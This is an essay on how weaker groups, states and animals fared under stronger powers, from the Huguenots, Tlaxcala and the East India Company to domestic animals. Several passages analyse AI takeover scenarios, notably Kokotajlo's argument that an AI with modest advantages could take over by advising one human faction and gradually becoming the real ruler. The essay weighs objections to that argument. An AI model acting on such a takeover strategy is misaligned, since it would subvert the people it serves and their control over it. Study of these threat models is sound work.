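The Huguenots also lost their protection under a strong king. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave them freedom of worship in many places, and a separate grant let them keep garrisons in some fortified towns. The crown took away the towns in 1629. After that they had only the king's promise to rely on, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, which Henry IV had declared perpetual and irrevocable.

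Within weeks of France outlawing Protestantism in 1685, Frederick William, the elector of Brandenburg-Prussia, offered the Huguenots a home. According to the Joint Data Center's review of later research, *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, about 200,000 Huguenots fled France, and 16,000 to 20,000 of them went to his lands, which had 1.5 million people. The elector gave them abandoned houses, several years without taxes and the right to join guilds. His terms for Jews were much harsher. In 1671 he had admitted fifty wealthy Jewish families from Vienna for twenty years, charged each a yearly protection fee and refused them a synagogue. The Huguenots were Calvinists, as he was, so their skills alone can't explain their better terms.

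Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, matched lists of Huguenot settlers in 1700 with 1802 records of what Prussian firms bought and produced. Textile workshops were more productive in towns where more Huguenots had settled a century earlier. The Huguenots might have picked towns that were already doing well, but the result held up when Hornung used plague losses during the Thirty Years' War to predict where they settled, since many went to towns that had lost people. This method assumes that the plague had no other lasting effect on textile production, which is plausible but hard to prove.

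Prussians could learn the Huguenots' skills, yet the Huguenots suffered no wave of violence like those against Jews elsewhere. Copying a minority's skills is evidently not enough to cause an attack. Hornung (2019) pointed out that Berlin was growing quickly and had no major slumps or epidemics that people might have blamed on newcomers. The city also lacked an established merchant elite, so immigrants may have had fewer local competitors. In an earlier version of the study, Hornung (2018) found that Berlin's mixture of Huguenots, Jews and Bohemians produced a much wider range of textiles than any one group did.

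### What the expellers lost

The expelled minorities lost the most, including their homes and often their lives. The societies that expelled them also suffered, though it is hard to say how much. Districts of France that the Huguenots had left still seem to have produced slightly less in 1860, and the damage was worst in isolated places where nobody else had the same knowledge.

Anderson and colleagues cite Pascali's work on Italy, where the areas under Spanish rule expelled their Jews in 1541. Those areas are still less financially developed than cities that had Jewish pawnbanks or the charitable Christian lenders that competed with them. But northern and southern Italy have differed in many other ways since 1541, so the expulsion can explain only part of the gap.

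Uganda's losses came much faster. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of the country's South Asians ninety days to leave. He made no exception for the Ismailis, a Muslim trading community whom Jha singled out as unusually well accepted in East Africa because they paid for local services and refused to bribe politicians. Amin gave many of the expelled Asians' shops and factories to soldiers and supporters, who lacked the owners' suppliers, credit and experience, and many of the businesses soon failed. In the 1990s a later government invited the Asians back and returned much of their property.

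## Dealing with a stronger foreign power

A whole society that faces a stronger state can rarely move to another country, as Uganda's Asians could. But it can fight at once, ally with the stronger state, pay to be left alone, hire the other side's soldiers, copy its methods, or set it against its rivals. The best choice depends partly on whether the gap in power is growing, because the stronger state may abandon a fair deal once it no longer needs one.

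### Fighting before the gap widens

Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* shows why a weakening state may start a war that both sides would rather avoid. In an invented example, two states are disputing land that yields 100 a year for six years. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning all of it if it fights now, but only a 10% chance from next year, because its rival is buying better guns. A war would cost the weaker state 10.

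If the weaker state fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 600 − 10 = 230. If it waits, the stronger state can give it at most the full 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.1 × 500 − 10 = 40 to the weaker state, so the stronger state would offer it only 40 for the remaining five years. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to the weaker state, so it attacks.

If war also costs the stronger state 10, it expects 350 from fighting. Both states would do better than by fighting if the weaker one received 40 a year, or 240 in all, and the stronger one kept the other 360. But from the second year the stronger state could cut the payment to 8 a year without provoking a war, and nobody could stop it. This is the commitment problem that Han Xin had with Liu Bang, and it gets worse as the expected shift in power grows.

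| Weaker state's chance of winning from next year | Best peace it can count on | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 265 | 230 |
| 28% | 230 | 230 |
| 20% | 190 | 230 |
| 10% | 140 | 230 |

Raising the cost of war does surprisingly little to deter the weaker state, because it reduces the value of fighting next year as well as now. The cost would have to rise from 10 to more than 140 before the weaker state preferred peace.

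The weaker state in this example knows exactly what its rival wants and doesn't expect an attack. Fearon pointed out that it instead fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind both wars over strategic territory and wars in which each side gains by striking first.

In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands and other territory from Finland, saying he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the new positions to demand more. They lost the war that followed and had to give up about a tenth of their territory, but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer. Finland was also harder to invade than the Baltic states, so its resistance may not be the only reason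 it survived.

A rising state can sometimes prevent a war by limiting its own future strength. Some states have created demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why states don't do this more often. But the stronger side often can't hand over what makes it strong, such as its shipyards or its people's resistance to smallpox. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state that is about to build superintelligent AI, and argues that there is a significant risk of rivals attacking first.

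Paying for peace works best when neither side expects a big change. In 1005 China's Song dynasty, which was rich but had a weak cavalry, agreed to give the Liao empire to its north 100,000 taels of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. The peace lasted more than a century, during which the payments increased once. Then, hoping to recover lost land, the Song allied with the Jurchen, who were rebelling against the Liao. The Jurchen saw how badly the Song army fought. They destroyed the Liao in 1125 and captured the Song capital two years later.

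### Tlaxcala joins Cortés

Tlaxcala also joined a newcomer against an old enemy. It was a confederation of four small states east of Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (Aztecs). The Mexica and their allies had conquered most of Tlaxcala's neighbours and could cut off its supply of goods such as salt.

In August 1519, envoys brought Tlaxcala's leaders an offer of alliance from the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés. Maxixcatzin wanted to accept, but Xicotencatl the younger wanted to attack because the Spaniards might be working with the Mexica. According to Ocon's *La República de Los Indios*, a third leader proposed doing both. The council would send friendly messages while its soldiers attacked, and would blame other groups in the area if they lost.

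The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés in September, failed to drive him off and made peace. Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, stressed that they, like several other peoples, became allies of the Spaniards only after being defeated. The fighting probably also showed them how useful the Spaniards could be against the Mexica.

Ocon puts the Tlaxcalan force at 10,000 to 12,000 men, alongside about 200 Spaniards. For the final siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies from many states, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. All these figures are rough.

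The alliance nearly ended in the summer of 1520, when the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have killed them. Ocon reports that the Mexica offered Tlaxcala a quarter of their territory to kill the Spaniards. Xicotencatl was in favour, but the council refused. The Mexica could have taken the land back once the Spaniards were dead. Nobody could enforce the Spaniards' promises either, but the Spaniards were few, beaten and far from home, and the Tlaxcalans could hardly have guessed how many more would come. In 1521 Cortés had Xicotencatl executed for desertion.

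Tlaxcalans later said Cortés had promised them several towns and freedom from tribute. The crown granted the tribute exemption, but Gibson found that it never took effect and that they paid every year from 1521. They also had to work outside the province, for instance on the cathedral in Puebla, despite another exemption. Many of their other privileges were honorary or short-lived.

Tlaxcala benefited more from self-government. In 1535 the king gave it a charter and a coat of arms, and in 1540 he promised to keep it permanently under the crown. An agreement in 1545 set up a council of twenty-one and a governorship that rotated among the four states, with 220 nobles as electors. The council kept a lawyer in Mexico City, and Tlaxcala sent five delegations to Spain between 1527 and 1585. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* links this lobbying to the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a very large painting of the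 alliance that the council planned in about 1552. Gibson noticed that the Tlaxcalans had apparently left their 1519 battles against the Spanish out of the history they told the king.

Other peoples had less success. Huejotzingo, a neighbour that had also helped Cortés, complained to the king in 1560 that it owed a crushing tribute even though, unlike Tlaxcala, it had never fought the Spaniards. The Purhépecha, who ruled an empire west of the Mexica, submitted without a war and at first kept their autonomy. In 1530 the conquistador Nuño de Guzmán attacked them anyway, on the grounds that they had not handed over enough gold.

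Treaties did not protect Tlaxcala from disease. Ocon estimates that its population fell from 500,000 at the conquest to 60,000 by 1600, a loss of 88%. Elsewhere he gives the earlier population as 650,000, and other estimates are much lower. *La epidemiología, una propuesta para explicar la despoblación americana* (Malvido, 2002) concluded that New Spain as a whole lost up to 90% of its people in a century, so Tlaxcala seems to have done no better than its neighbours. *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI* (2023) lists three great epidemics, in 1520–21, 1544–48 and 1576–80, but questions the population totals historians have calculated from tribute records.

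The deaths also weakened the council. Gibson wrote that it was strong in about 1550 because the province had many Indians and few Spaniards. By 1600 there were more masters and fewer workers. Spanish cattle damaged the crops, and the council could not pay its tribute. The authorities jailed its officials, which stopped the government for months.

Martínez Baracs's *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700* (1998) gives a more favourable account of the longer period. The Indian government survived and kept Spanish settlers from gaining political representation, and in the late eighteenth century the province avoided being absorbed by richer Puebla. A document described in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows Tlaxcalans still defending their privileges between 1732 and 1808. Tlaxcala is now a state of Mexico.

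### Could a few hundred men take an empire?

Kokotajlo treated the conquest of Mexico as one of three cases in which a small force quickly took over a large region. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

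Kokotajlo argued that better weapons alone could not explain conquests such as Cortés's in Mexico. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have succeeded. He guessed that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised in earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. An AI might therefore need only modest advantages to take over. It could advise one human faction in a conflict and gradually become the real ruler.

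Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main reason Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, and he thought this was because Africans, unlike Native Americans, already had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such takeovers might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books.

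He answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that Cortés had captured the Mexica ruler and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and even a 90% loss would have left the Mexica far more numerous than the Spaniards. The dates support his point about how Cortés gained allies. But smallpox killed the next Mexica ruler in 1520, a few months before the siege, and later epidemics left the allies too weak to hold the Spaniards to their promises. Disease may therefore explain Spain's lasting control better than it explains Cortés's victory.

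Another objection is that Cortés's force was large. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. He agreed that diplomacy had been crucial, and thought this made an AI takeover easier to imagine, since an AI could also recruit people. But Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies had already been fighting the Mexica for decades. He tipped the balance between existing enemies, as the podestà did in Genoa, but more Spaniards kept arriving, whereas the podestà had to leave when his term ended.

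The Spanish technological advantage may also have been large. Bret Devereaux has described Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of Eurasia in military technology, counting horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations as well as guns. If he is right, the conquest of Mexico is weak evidence of what a small advantage can do.

Several conquistador expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo denied choosing only successes and wrote that the conquistadors had not had many failed attempts. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through the same region from 1539 and founded no colony. Florida had no emperor to capture and no large empire with resentful subjects to recruit. Afonso also failed when he attacked Aden in 1513, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to his rivals.

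### Hiring the East India Company

The English East India Company began as a trading business with forts on the Indian coast. In the 1740s it started training Indian soldiers, called sepoys, in European drill. The Mughal empire was breaking up, and the rulers of its former provinces wanted such troops to use against one another.

In 1757, a group of bankers and officers in Bengal conspired with the East India Company to replace the nawab, Bengal's ruler. At the battle of Plassey, the nawab had about 50,000 men against the Company's 3,000, but most of his army stood aside. The new nawab, Mir Jafar, had promised the Company and its officers so much money that he struggled to pay his own troops. The Company replaced him in 1760, then fought and defeated his successor.

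In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company stopped paying him within a few years. Taxes from one of the richest parts of India paid for the Company's army, so it could afford more soldiers than the rulers who were hiring its troops.

The nizam of Hyderabad needed soldiers because the Marathas, a group of states to his west, had beaten him in 1795. In a treaty of 1798, he agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for 6,000 sepoys, Indian soldiers serving the British East India Company. He also dismissed his own French-trained force of about 14,000 men and let the Company settle his disputes with other states. Two years later he gave up land to cover the cost permanently. His family kept the throne until 1948, for most of that time under British supervision.

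Unlike Carthage's soldiers, who had mutinied against their employer, these soldiers stayed loyal to the Company, which could withdraw them or turn them on the ruler who was paying for them. If he fell behind on payments, the Company took land instead. That reduced his revenue, so he could afford fewer troops of his own and depended even more on the Company's.

Awadh, a state next to Bengal, gradually lost its independence to the East India Company. In 1801 the Company took about half its territory in place of the yearly payment for its troops, made the nawab cut his own army, and had him promise to govern well with its advice. Thomas Munro, a senior Company officer, warned in 1817 that such arrangements made rulers lazy and cruel, because foreign troops protected them from their own subjects. The Company annexed Awadh for misgovernment in 1856, even though the last king had disarmed his soldiers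 and refused to sign the treaty giving up his rule.

Some Indian rulers tried to copy the Company's army instead. Mysore had good artillery and rockets, but Hyderabad and the Marathas helped the Company defeat it in 1792. Sindhia, one of the Maratha rulers, hired European officers to train his infantry. When he and the Company went to war in 1803, the Company offered the officers money to leave, and many did. The French might have helped Indian rulers resist the Company, but Britain's navy made it hard for them to send support.

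### Parliament and the Company

The British government also had trouble controlling the Company. A letter to India and its reply could take a year, and by the time ministers heard of a war, it might be over. Some members of Parliament owned Company shares, and others had made fortunes in India and used them to get elected.

Parliament's chance came in 1772, when the Company ran out of cash and asked for a loan. An act of 1773 created a governor-general and required the Company to show ministers its correspondence about Indian government. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's policy in India. The same act declared that conquest there was against the nation's wishes, but most of the conquests came later. Richard Wellesley, the governor-general who made the Hyderabad treaty, expanded the Company's territory so fast and spent so much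 that the directors recalled him in 1805, though they kept most of the land.

The Company also needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. In 1813 Parliament used the renewal to end the Company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether. In 1857 much of the Bengal army rebelled, including many soldiers from Awadh, and the next year Parliament transferred the government of India to the crown.

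Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company under its control, although the Company's charter, shareholders and creditors were all in Britain. The Indian rulers had no comparable means of controlling it. They gained little from Parliament's success, since the Crown kept Awadh and continued to supervise Hyderabad.

### Japan, Siam and Hawaii

In the nineteenth century, Western powers often demanded trading privileges before land. Their treaties with weaker states commonly limited import duties and let foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of local courts (extraterritoriality). Historians call these unequal treaties because the weaker state received no such rights in return.

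Japanese officials knew about China's defeat by Britain in 1842, and the Dutch told them that an American fleet was coming before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. They negotiated, and by 1858 had signed treaties with five powers in which Japan gave up control of its tariffs and legal authority over foreigners. Two domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and saw how far behind they were. They bought modern weapons and helped overthrow the shogun in 1868.

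The new government abolished the domains, introduced conscription and hired foreign experts, whom it replaced with Japanese as soon as it could. It also wrote a constitution and Western-style law codes, which weakened the argument that foreigners needed their own courts. The reforms took away the samurai's stipends and their monopoly on fighting, and some of them rebelled in 1877. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up extraterritoriality, which ended in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then Japan had forced an unequal treaty on Korea and annexed the country.

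Siam, now Thailand, signed a treaty with Britain in 1855 that limited import duties to 3%, ended most royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under the jurisdiction of their consul. King Mongkut then signed similar treaties with other countries so that Britain would not be the only power with interests there. His son Chulalongkorn created modern ministries, sent salaried officials to the provinces and gradually abolished slavery. He chose advisers from several countries, including a Belgian as general adviser.

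Siam also gave up a lot of land. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its claims east of the Mekong, in what is now Laos. It gave France more territory in 1904 and 1907, and ceded four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return it recovered some authority over foreign subjects, but the last foreign legal privileges lasted until the 1930s.

Hawaii began its reforms earlier than either. It adopted a constitution in 1840, and most of its people learned to read. In 1839 a French captain had forced it to accept a treaty that limited duties on French goods and let the French consul choose the juries that tried Frenchmen. In 1843 a British captain seized the islands and held them for five months before his government disowned him. Hawaiian envoys then persuaded Britain and France to recognise their country's independence.

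Some of the later reforms made Hawaii more vulnerable. From 1850 foreigners could buy land, and an 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar enter the United States duty-free. American planters grew rich and came to depend on that one market. In 1887 an armed group, mostly of foreign descent, forced King Kalakaua to accept a constitution that took away much of his power and deprived many Hawaiians and Asians of the vote. That year the United States also gained exclusive use of Pearl Harbor.

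When Queen Liliuokalani tried to restore the crown's powers in 1893, a similar group overthrew her while about 160 American marines and sailors stood nearby. President Cleveland condemned the coup but did not reverse it, and the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

| | Population about 1850 | Main losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Over 30 million | Control of tariffs until 1911; legal authority over foreigners until 1899 | Independent, then an empire |
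| Siam | Perhaps 5 million | Outlying territories; some legal authority until the 1930s | Independent |
| Hawaii | About 84,000 | Land, naval rights, then the crown's powers | Annexed in 1898 |

### Policy, geography and rivalry

All three countries reformed, so reform alone can't explain why Hawaii lost its independence. Burma also reformed under King Mindon, who ruled from 1853 to 1878. He modernised its taxes and coinage and sent envoys to Europe. But Burma bordered British India, and when his successor sought closer ties with France, Britain invaded in 1885.

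Siam lay between British and French colonies, and neither power wanted the other on its border. In 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of central Siam, but not out of the outlying territories, where Siam lost land. Rivalry protects a weak state only until one rival accepts something in exchange for letting the other take it. In 1890 Britain accepted French control of Madagascar in exchange for French acceptance of British control of Zanzibar, and France annexed Madagascar six years later.

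Hawaii had also benefited from rivalry in 1843, when Britain, France and the United States each wanted to keep the others out. By the 1890s only the United States cared enough to act. By then disease had reduced the native population to about 40,000, from at least 200,000 in 1778 and perhaps several times that. Better land and trade laws might have delayed the coup, but so few people probably could not have kept a valuable naval base from a determined great power.

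Japan had the most room to choose. It was far from Europe and had a large population, and the Civil War distracted the United States, which had opened it to trade. These advantages gave the government time, but its policies probably explain most of how quickly Japan escaped its unequal treaties. Siam's survival probably depended more on its position than on policy, though Chulalongkorn's reforms made the country easier to defend and gave foreigners fewer excuses to intervene. These judgements rest on a handful of cases that differed in many ways at once.

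King Kalakaua of Hawaii saw the danger of depending on one power. On a visit to Tokyo in 1881, he proposed a league of Asian and Pacific states and a marriage between his niece and a Japanese prince. The Japanese government declined both, apparently to avoid offending the United States.

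## Domestication and other relations between people and animals

Animals can't write to another government and propose terms, as King Kalakaua could, and people are better than animals at most of the things that decide who controls land and food. Still, some species have fared very differently from others under human power. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, but the aurochs, the wild ox they descend from, died out in 1627. An aurochs was probably no less intelligent than a cow, so the size of the capability gap between people and animals can't explain the difference.

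### Three routes to domestication

This is partly because some animal populations changed genetically while living beside people or under their management. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) describes three ways this happened, using the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's scheme.

On the commensal route, wild animals came to human camps to eat leftovers or the mice that the leftovers attracted. The less fearful ones got more food, so the population grew tamer without anyone choosing which animals bred. Dogs are the usual example. Larson and Fuller suggested that some wolves began to follow bands of hunter-gatherers, much as one population of wolves in North America now follows the caribou it eats.

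On the prey route, people hunted the animals first and herded them later. As game grew scarce in the Near East, hunters began to kill mainly young males and spare the females, which would produce more young. Sheep, goats and cattle probably became domestic this way between 10,500 and 10,000 years ago. The hunters seem to have wanted only to keep a supply of meat. At Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel, people had severely overhunted wild cattle and pigs before they domesticated them.

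Only the directed route to domestication began with a plan. People who already kept livestock caught horses, donkeys and camels, mostly for transport. Most small pets were also domesticated this way, and all pet hamsters descend from a brother and sister that were taken from the Syrian desert in 1930. The directed route has fewer stages than the others, as *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* notes, and so fewer points at which it can fail, but it still failed with zebras.

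Dogs were the first animals people domesticated, and geneticists have recently pushed back the date of the oldest confirmed dogs by nearly 5,000 years. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, used DNA to identify a 15,800-year-old dog from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and a 14,300-year-old one from Gough's Cave in England. The two dogs were more alike genetically than the people they lived with were, which suggests that different human groups exchanged dogs. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, tested 216 sets of remains and found that a 14,200-year-old Swiss dog shared ancestry with later dogs all over the world. This is evidence against the idea that Europeans domesticated dogs entirely separately. Nobody knows where or when wolves first became dogs. Estimates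 range from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago, and several older bones that archaeologists had identified as dogs turned out to be from wolves.

A dog from about the same time was buried with two people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany. Marsh and colleagues note that it had survived an illness that would have killed it without long nursing. It can't have been much use while it was ill, so somebody was probably fond of it.

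Domestic cats reached Europe much later than researchers used to think. De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues compared 87 ancient and modern genomes in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* and concluded that the cats came about 2,000 years ago, not with the first farmers. Joris Peters, an archaeologist quoted in SNSB's *Later than expected*, thinks wildcats in North Africa had settled in ports and grain-growing villages, where they could eat rodents and fish waste. But living near people did not always lead to domestication. Han, Hu and colleagues found in *The late arrival of domestic cats in China via the Silk Road* that the small cats in early Chinese settlements were leopard cats, a different species that lived beside people for about 3,500 years but never became house cats.

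*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a population is domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside the environments that people create. In bargaining terms, such a population has lost its outside option. People tend to think of domestic animals as those under human control, but this definition also covers house sparrows, which nobody owns, and the 76–83% of dogs that live outside direct human control. In one Mediterranean forest, researchers ran camera traps for 4,000 nights and saw cats only at farms still in use.

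### Breeding foxes for tameness

Once people control an animal's breeding, they can also change how it feels about them. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known test of this in 1959, with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His colleague Trut (1999) wrote in *Early Canid Domestication* that Belyaev considered tameness the most important quality in determining how well an animal would adapt to life with people.

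An experimenter tested each fox by approaching it and trying to touch it, and the team bred only the friendliest. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, these were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. By the sixth generation, a few foxes whimpered for attention and licked the staff, and the team called these foxes elite.

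| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th | 70–80% |

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. Popular accounts often say that he started with wild foxes, and even Trut's later article in Scientific American was titled *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and mothers often ate their young, so the Canadian farms' stock came from the few that could cope. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. Belyaev also tried the experiment with wild river otters, but few bred and he gave up.

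The Canadian origin helps to explain why the foxes' behaviour changed so fast, but doesn't cast doubt on the change itself. It is a bigger problem for Belyaev's other claim, that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Some of these traits had already appeared in Canada, and most of the tame foxes never had them. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the others, curled tails in 9% and 1%, and ears that were slow to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17%. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. The dispute weakens one of Wrangham's comparisons between humans and domesticated animals.

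Tameness probably made the foxes' lives easier. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports a study in which foxes bred for tameness for more than 30 generations had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than ordinary farm foxes, both before and after being caught and held. The groups were small, with at most 19 foxes in each. The tame foxes coped better without any improvement in the farm. A party that controls another's breeding can reduce the other's distress by breeding it to cope better instead of improving its conditions.

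### More animals, worse lives

Domestic animals have done extremely well in terms of numbers. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that people, livestock and pets make up 94% of the world's mammals by weight. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species.

But people also kill more than 75 billion chickens a year, most of them at about six weeks old. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues gave the same feed to a strain of meat chicken from 1957 and one from 2005. After eight weeks the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 strain 4.2 kg. Many fast-growing birds have painful legs or weak hearts, because breeders selected for growth and the rest of the body did not keep up.

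An owner has reason to look after whatever he sells, but not necessarily the animal's comfort. Suppose a shed can hold 10,000 chickens with 3% dying early, or 16,000 with 6% dying early. The farmer can sell 9,700 birds in the first case and 15,040 in the second. If space is expensive and chicks are cheap, he makes more money by crowding them, though each bird is twice as likely to die early. Some uses reward better treatment. For example, a frightened cow gives less milk, and a lame racehorse can't win prize money.

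Being useful to people can also destroy an animal population that nobody owns. In the 1870s American tanners learned to turn bison hides into good leather, much of which went into belts for factory machines. Bison numbers fell from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand by about 1890. A hunter had little reason to spare a bison because the next hunter could kill it, whereas a rancher still owned any cow he spared. Most of the several hundred thousand bison in North America today are livestock.

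### Horses after the motor vehicle

Even an owned and useful animal is in danger if a substitute appears. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, although the animals could still pull as well as before.

The weaker party in a trade may earn too little to cover its food, even if, as economists sometimes argue, it will always have something to offer. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that when one party is better at every task, both can still gain if the other concentrates on whatever it does least badly. Suppose a horse costs 30 a week to keep, and hauling the same loads by truck costs 50. The horse's work is then worth 50, and its owner gains 20 a week by keeping it. If the price of trucking falls to 25, nobody will pay more than that for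 the horse's work, so the owner loses 5 a week. The economist Gregory Clark made the same point about British horses, which could always have stayed in work at some wage, but not one that would have paid for their feed.

Horses also took up land that had other uses. At their peak, horses and mules ate the crops from about a quarter of American cropland. Duvenaud feared that people might one day face this kind of competition from digital minds.

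The decline was mostly quiet. Owners stopped breeding horses, let some grow old, and sold many for slaughter. In the 1920s an Illinois company started canning horsemeat as dog food. Working horses had often led hard lives, so the fall in numbers doesn't mean the average horse was worse off. The United States now has roughly 7 million horses, most of them kept for riding, racing and company. Their numbers recovered because people grew richer and liked horses.

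The same affection protects horses that do no work. Hunters used to sell the wild horses of the American West for pet food. In 1971 Congress called the horses symbols of the pioneer spirit and made it illegal to kill or capture them without permission on most federal land in the West. They compete with cattle for grass, and in many years the government still rounds up thousands of them.

Usefulness therefore protects an animal only if the animal is worth more alive than dead, someone can profit from keeping it alive, and there is no cheaper way to do its job. Even then, usefulness protects only the number of animals.

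### Honeyguides and fishing dolphins

A few wild animals cooperate with people without belonging to them. The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax but can't easily get it, because bees sting and often nest inside trees. People can calm bees with smoke and open a tree with an axe, but they have trouble finding the nests. The bird chatters at a honey-hunter and flies from tree to tree to lead him to a nest. The hunter takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax he leaves behind.

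Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. In an experiment reported in 2016, Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether the call meant anything to the birds. They walked through the bush with hunters, playing either the call or a control sound, such as human words or the song of a dove. A bird guided them on 33% of walks with control sounds and 66% of walks with the honey call. The call also raised the chance that a bird would show them a nest from 16% to 54%.

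The birds appear to learn the local signal. In a later study with Brian Wood, Spottiswoode found that honeyguides in Tanzania were more than three times as likely to respond to the whistle of the local Hadza hunters as to the Yao trill. In Mozambique the birds were almost twice as likely to respond to the trill as to the whistle.

A honeyguide can't make the hunters it guides share the wax. Yao hunters usually leave wax out for it, but Hadza hunters often bury or burn the leftover comb, and some say that a hungry bird will guide them again. The bird's main protection is that it can lose interest in people, since it also eats insects and can get some wax by itself. In parts of Africa where people now buy sugar or keep bees in hives, fewer people follow honeyguides. Unlike the horses, the birds there did not lose their whole livelihood when they lost their human partners.

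For more than a century, fishermen at Laguna in southern Brazil have stood in murky water with nets and waited for bottlenose dolphins to drive mullet towards them. They throw their nets when a dolphin dives in a particular way, and the dolphins catch fish that the nets scatter. Mauricio Cantor, Damien Farine and Fábio Daura-Jorge reported in 2023 that fishermen were 17 times as likely to catch something when dolphins were there, and caught nearly four times as many fish when they timed the throw to a dolphin's cue. Dolphins that often fished this way had a survival rate 13% higher than the others, possibly because they spent less time near illegal nets that could drown them. The main threat to the practice is that mullet are becoming scarcer, and if that continues, both fishermen and dolphins will have little reason to take part.

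### Why people do not trade with ants

When someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants, usually because ants have nothing people want and people could take it if they did. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, thought this reasoning was mostly wrong. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops, or inspect the foundations of a house. People can't take these services by force, because they need the ants to do the work.

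Grace estimated the cost of having ants clean a cafeteria floor. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs about $3 as sugar, so an offer of $5 should attract them. She estimated that a colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and that about 50 grams of crumbs fall in a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. The figures are rough, but ants that eat 2 kg a day can presumably carry more than 70 grams, which would strengthen her case.

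Grace argued that the deal fails because people can't tell ants what they want or offer to pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so the comparison fails in the most important respect. She conceded that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. By then, people might have less to offer an AI than ants could offer people if ants and people could communicate.

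Some readers objected that Grace's argument put too much weight on language. They argued that ants can't think flexibly enough to do most of the jobs on her list, and that a far more capable AI might find people limited in the same way. Grace had partly answered this by noting that simple deals need few shared ideas. Honeyguides are evidence for her point, since a bird and a hunter can cooperate using a trill and some chattering.

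The stronger objection is about animals that do understand people. A dog can learn what its owner wants and work for a reward, but a film dog that earns its trainer a fortune gets only biscuits. If a breed is disobedient, people breed a more obedient one. Beekeepers breed their queens, take the honey and often replace it with sugar syrup. On this view, people would own talking ants, breed better ones or find a machine to do the job rather than trade with them. Grace's defenders replied that many owners care what their pets want and spend heavily on it, though that is closer to family life than to trade.

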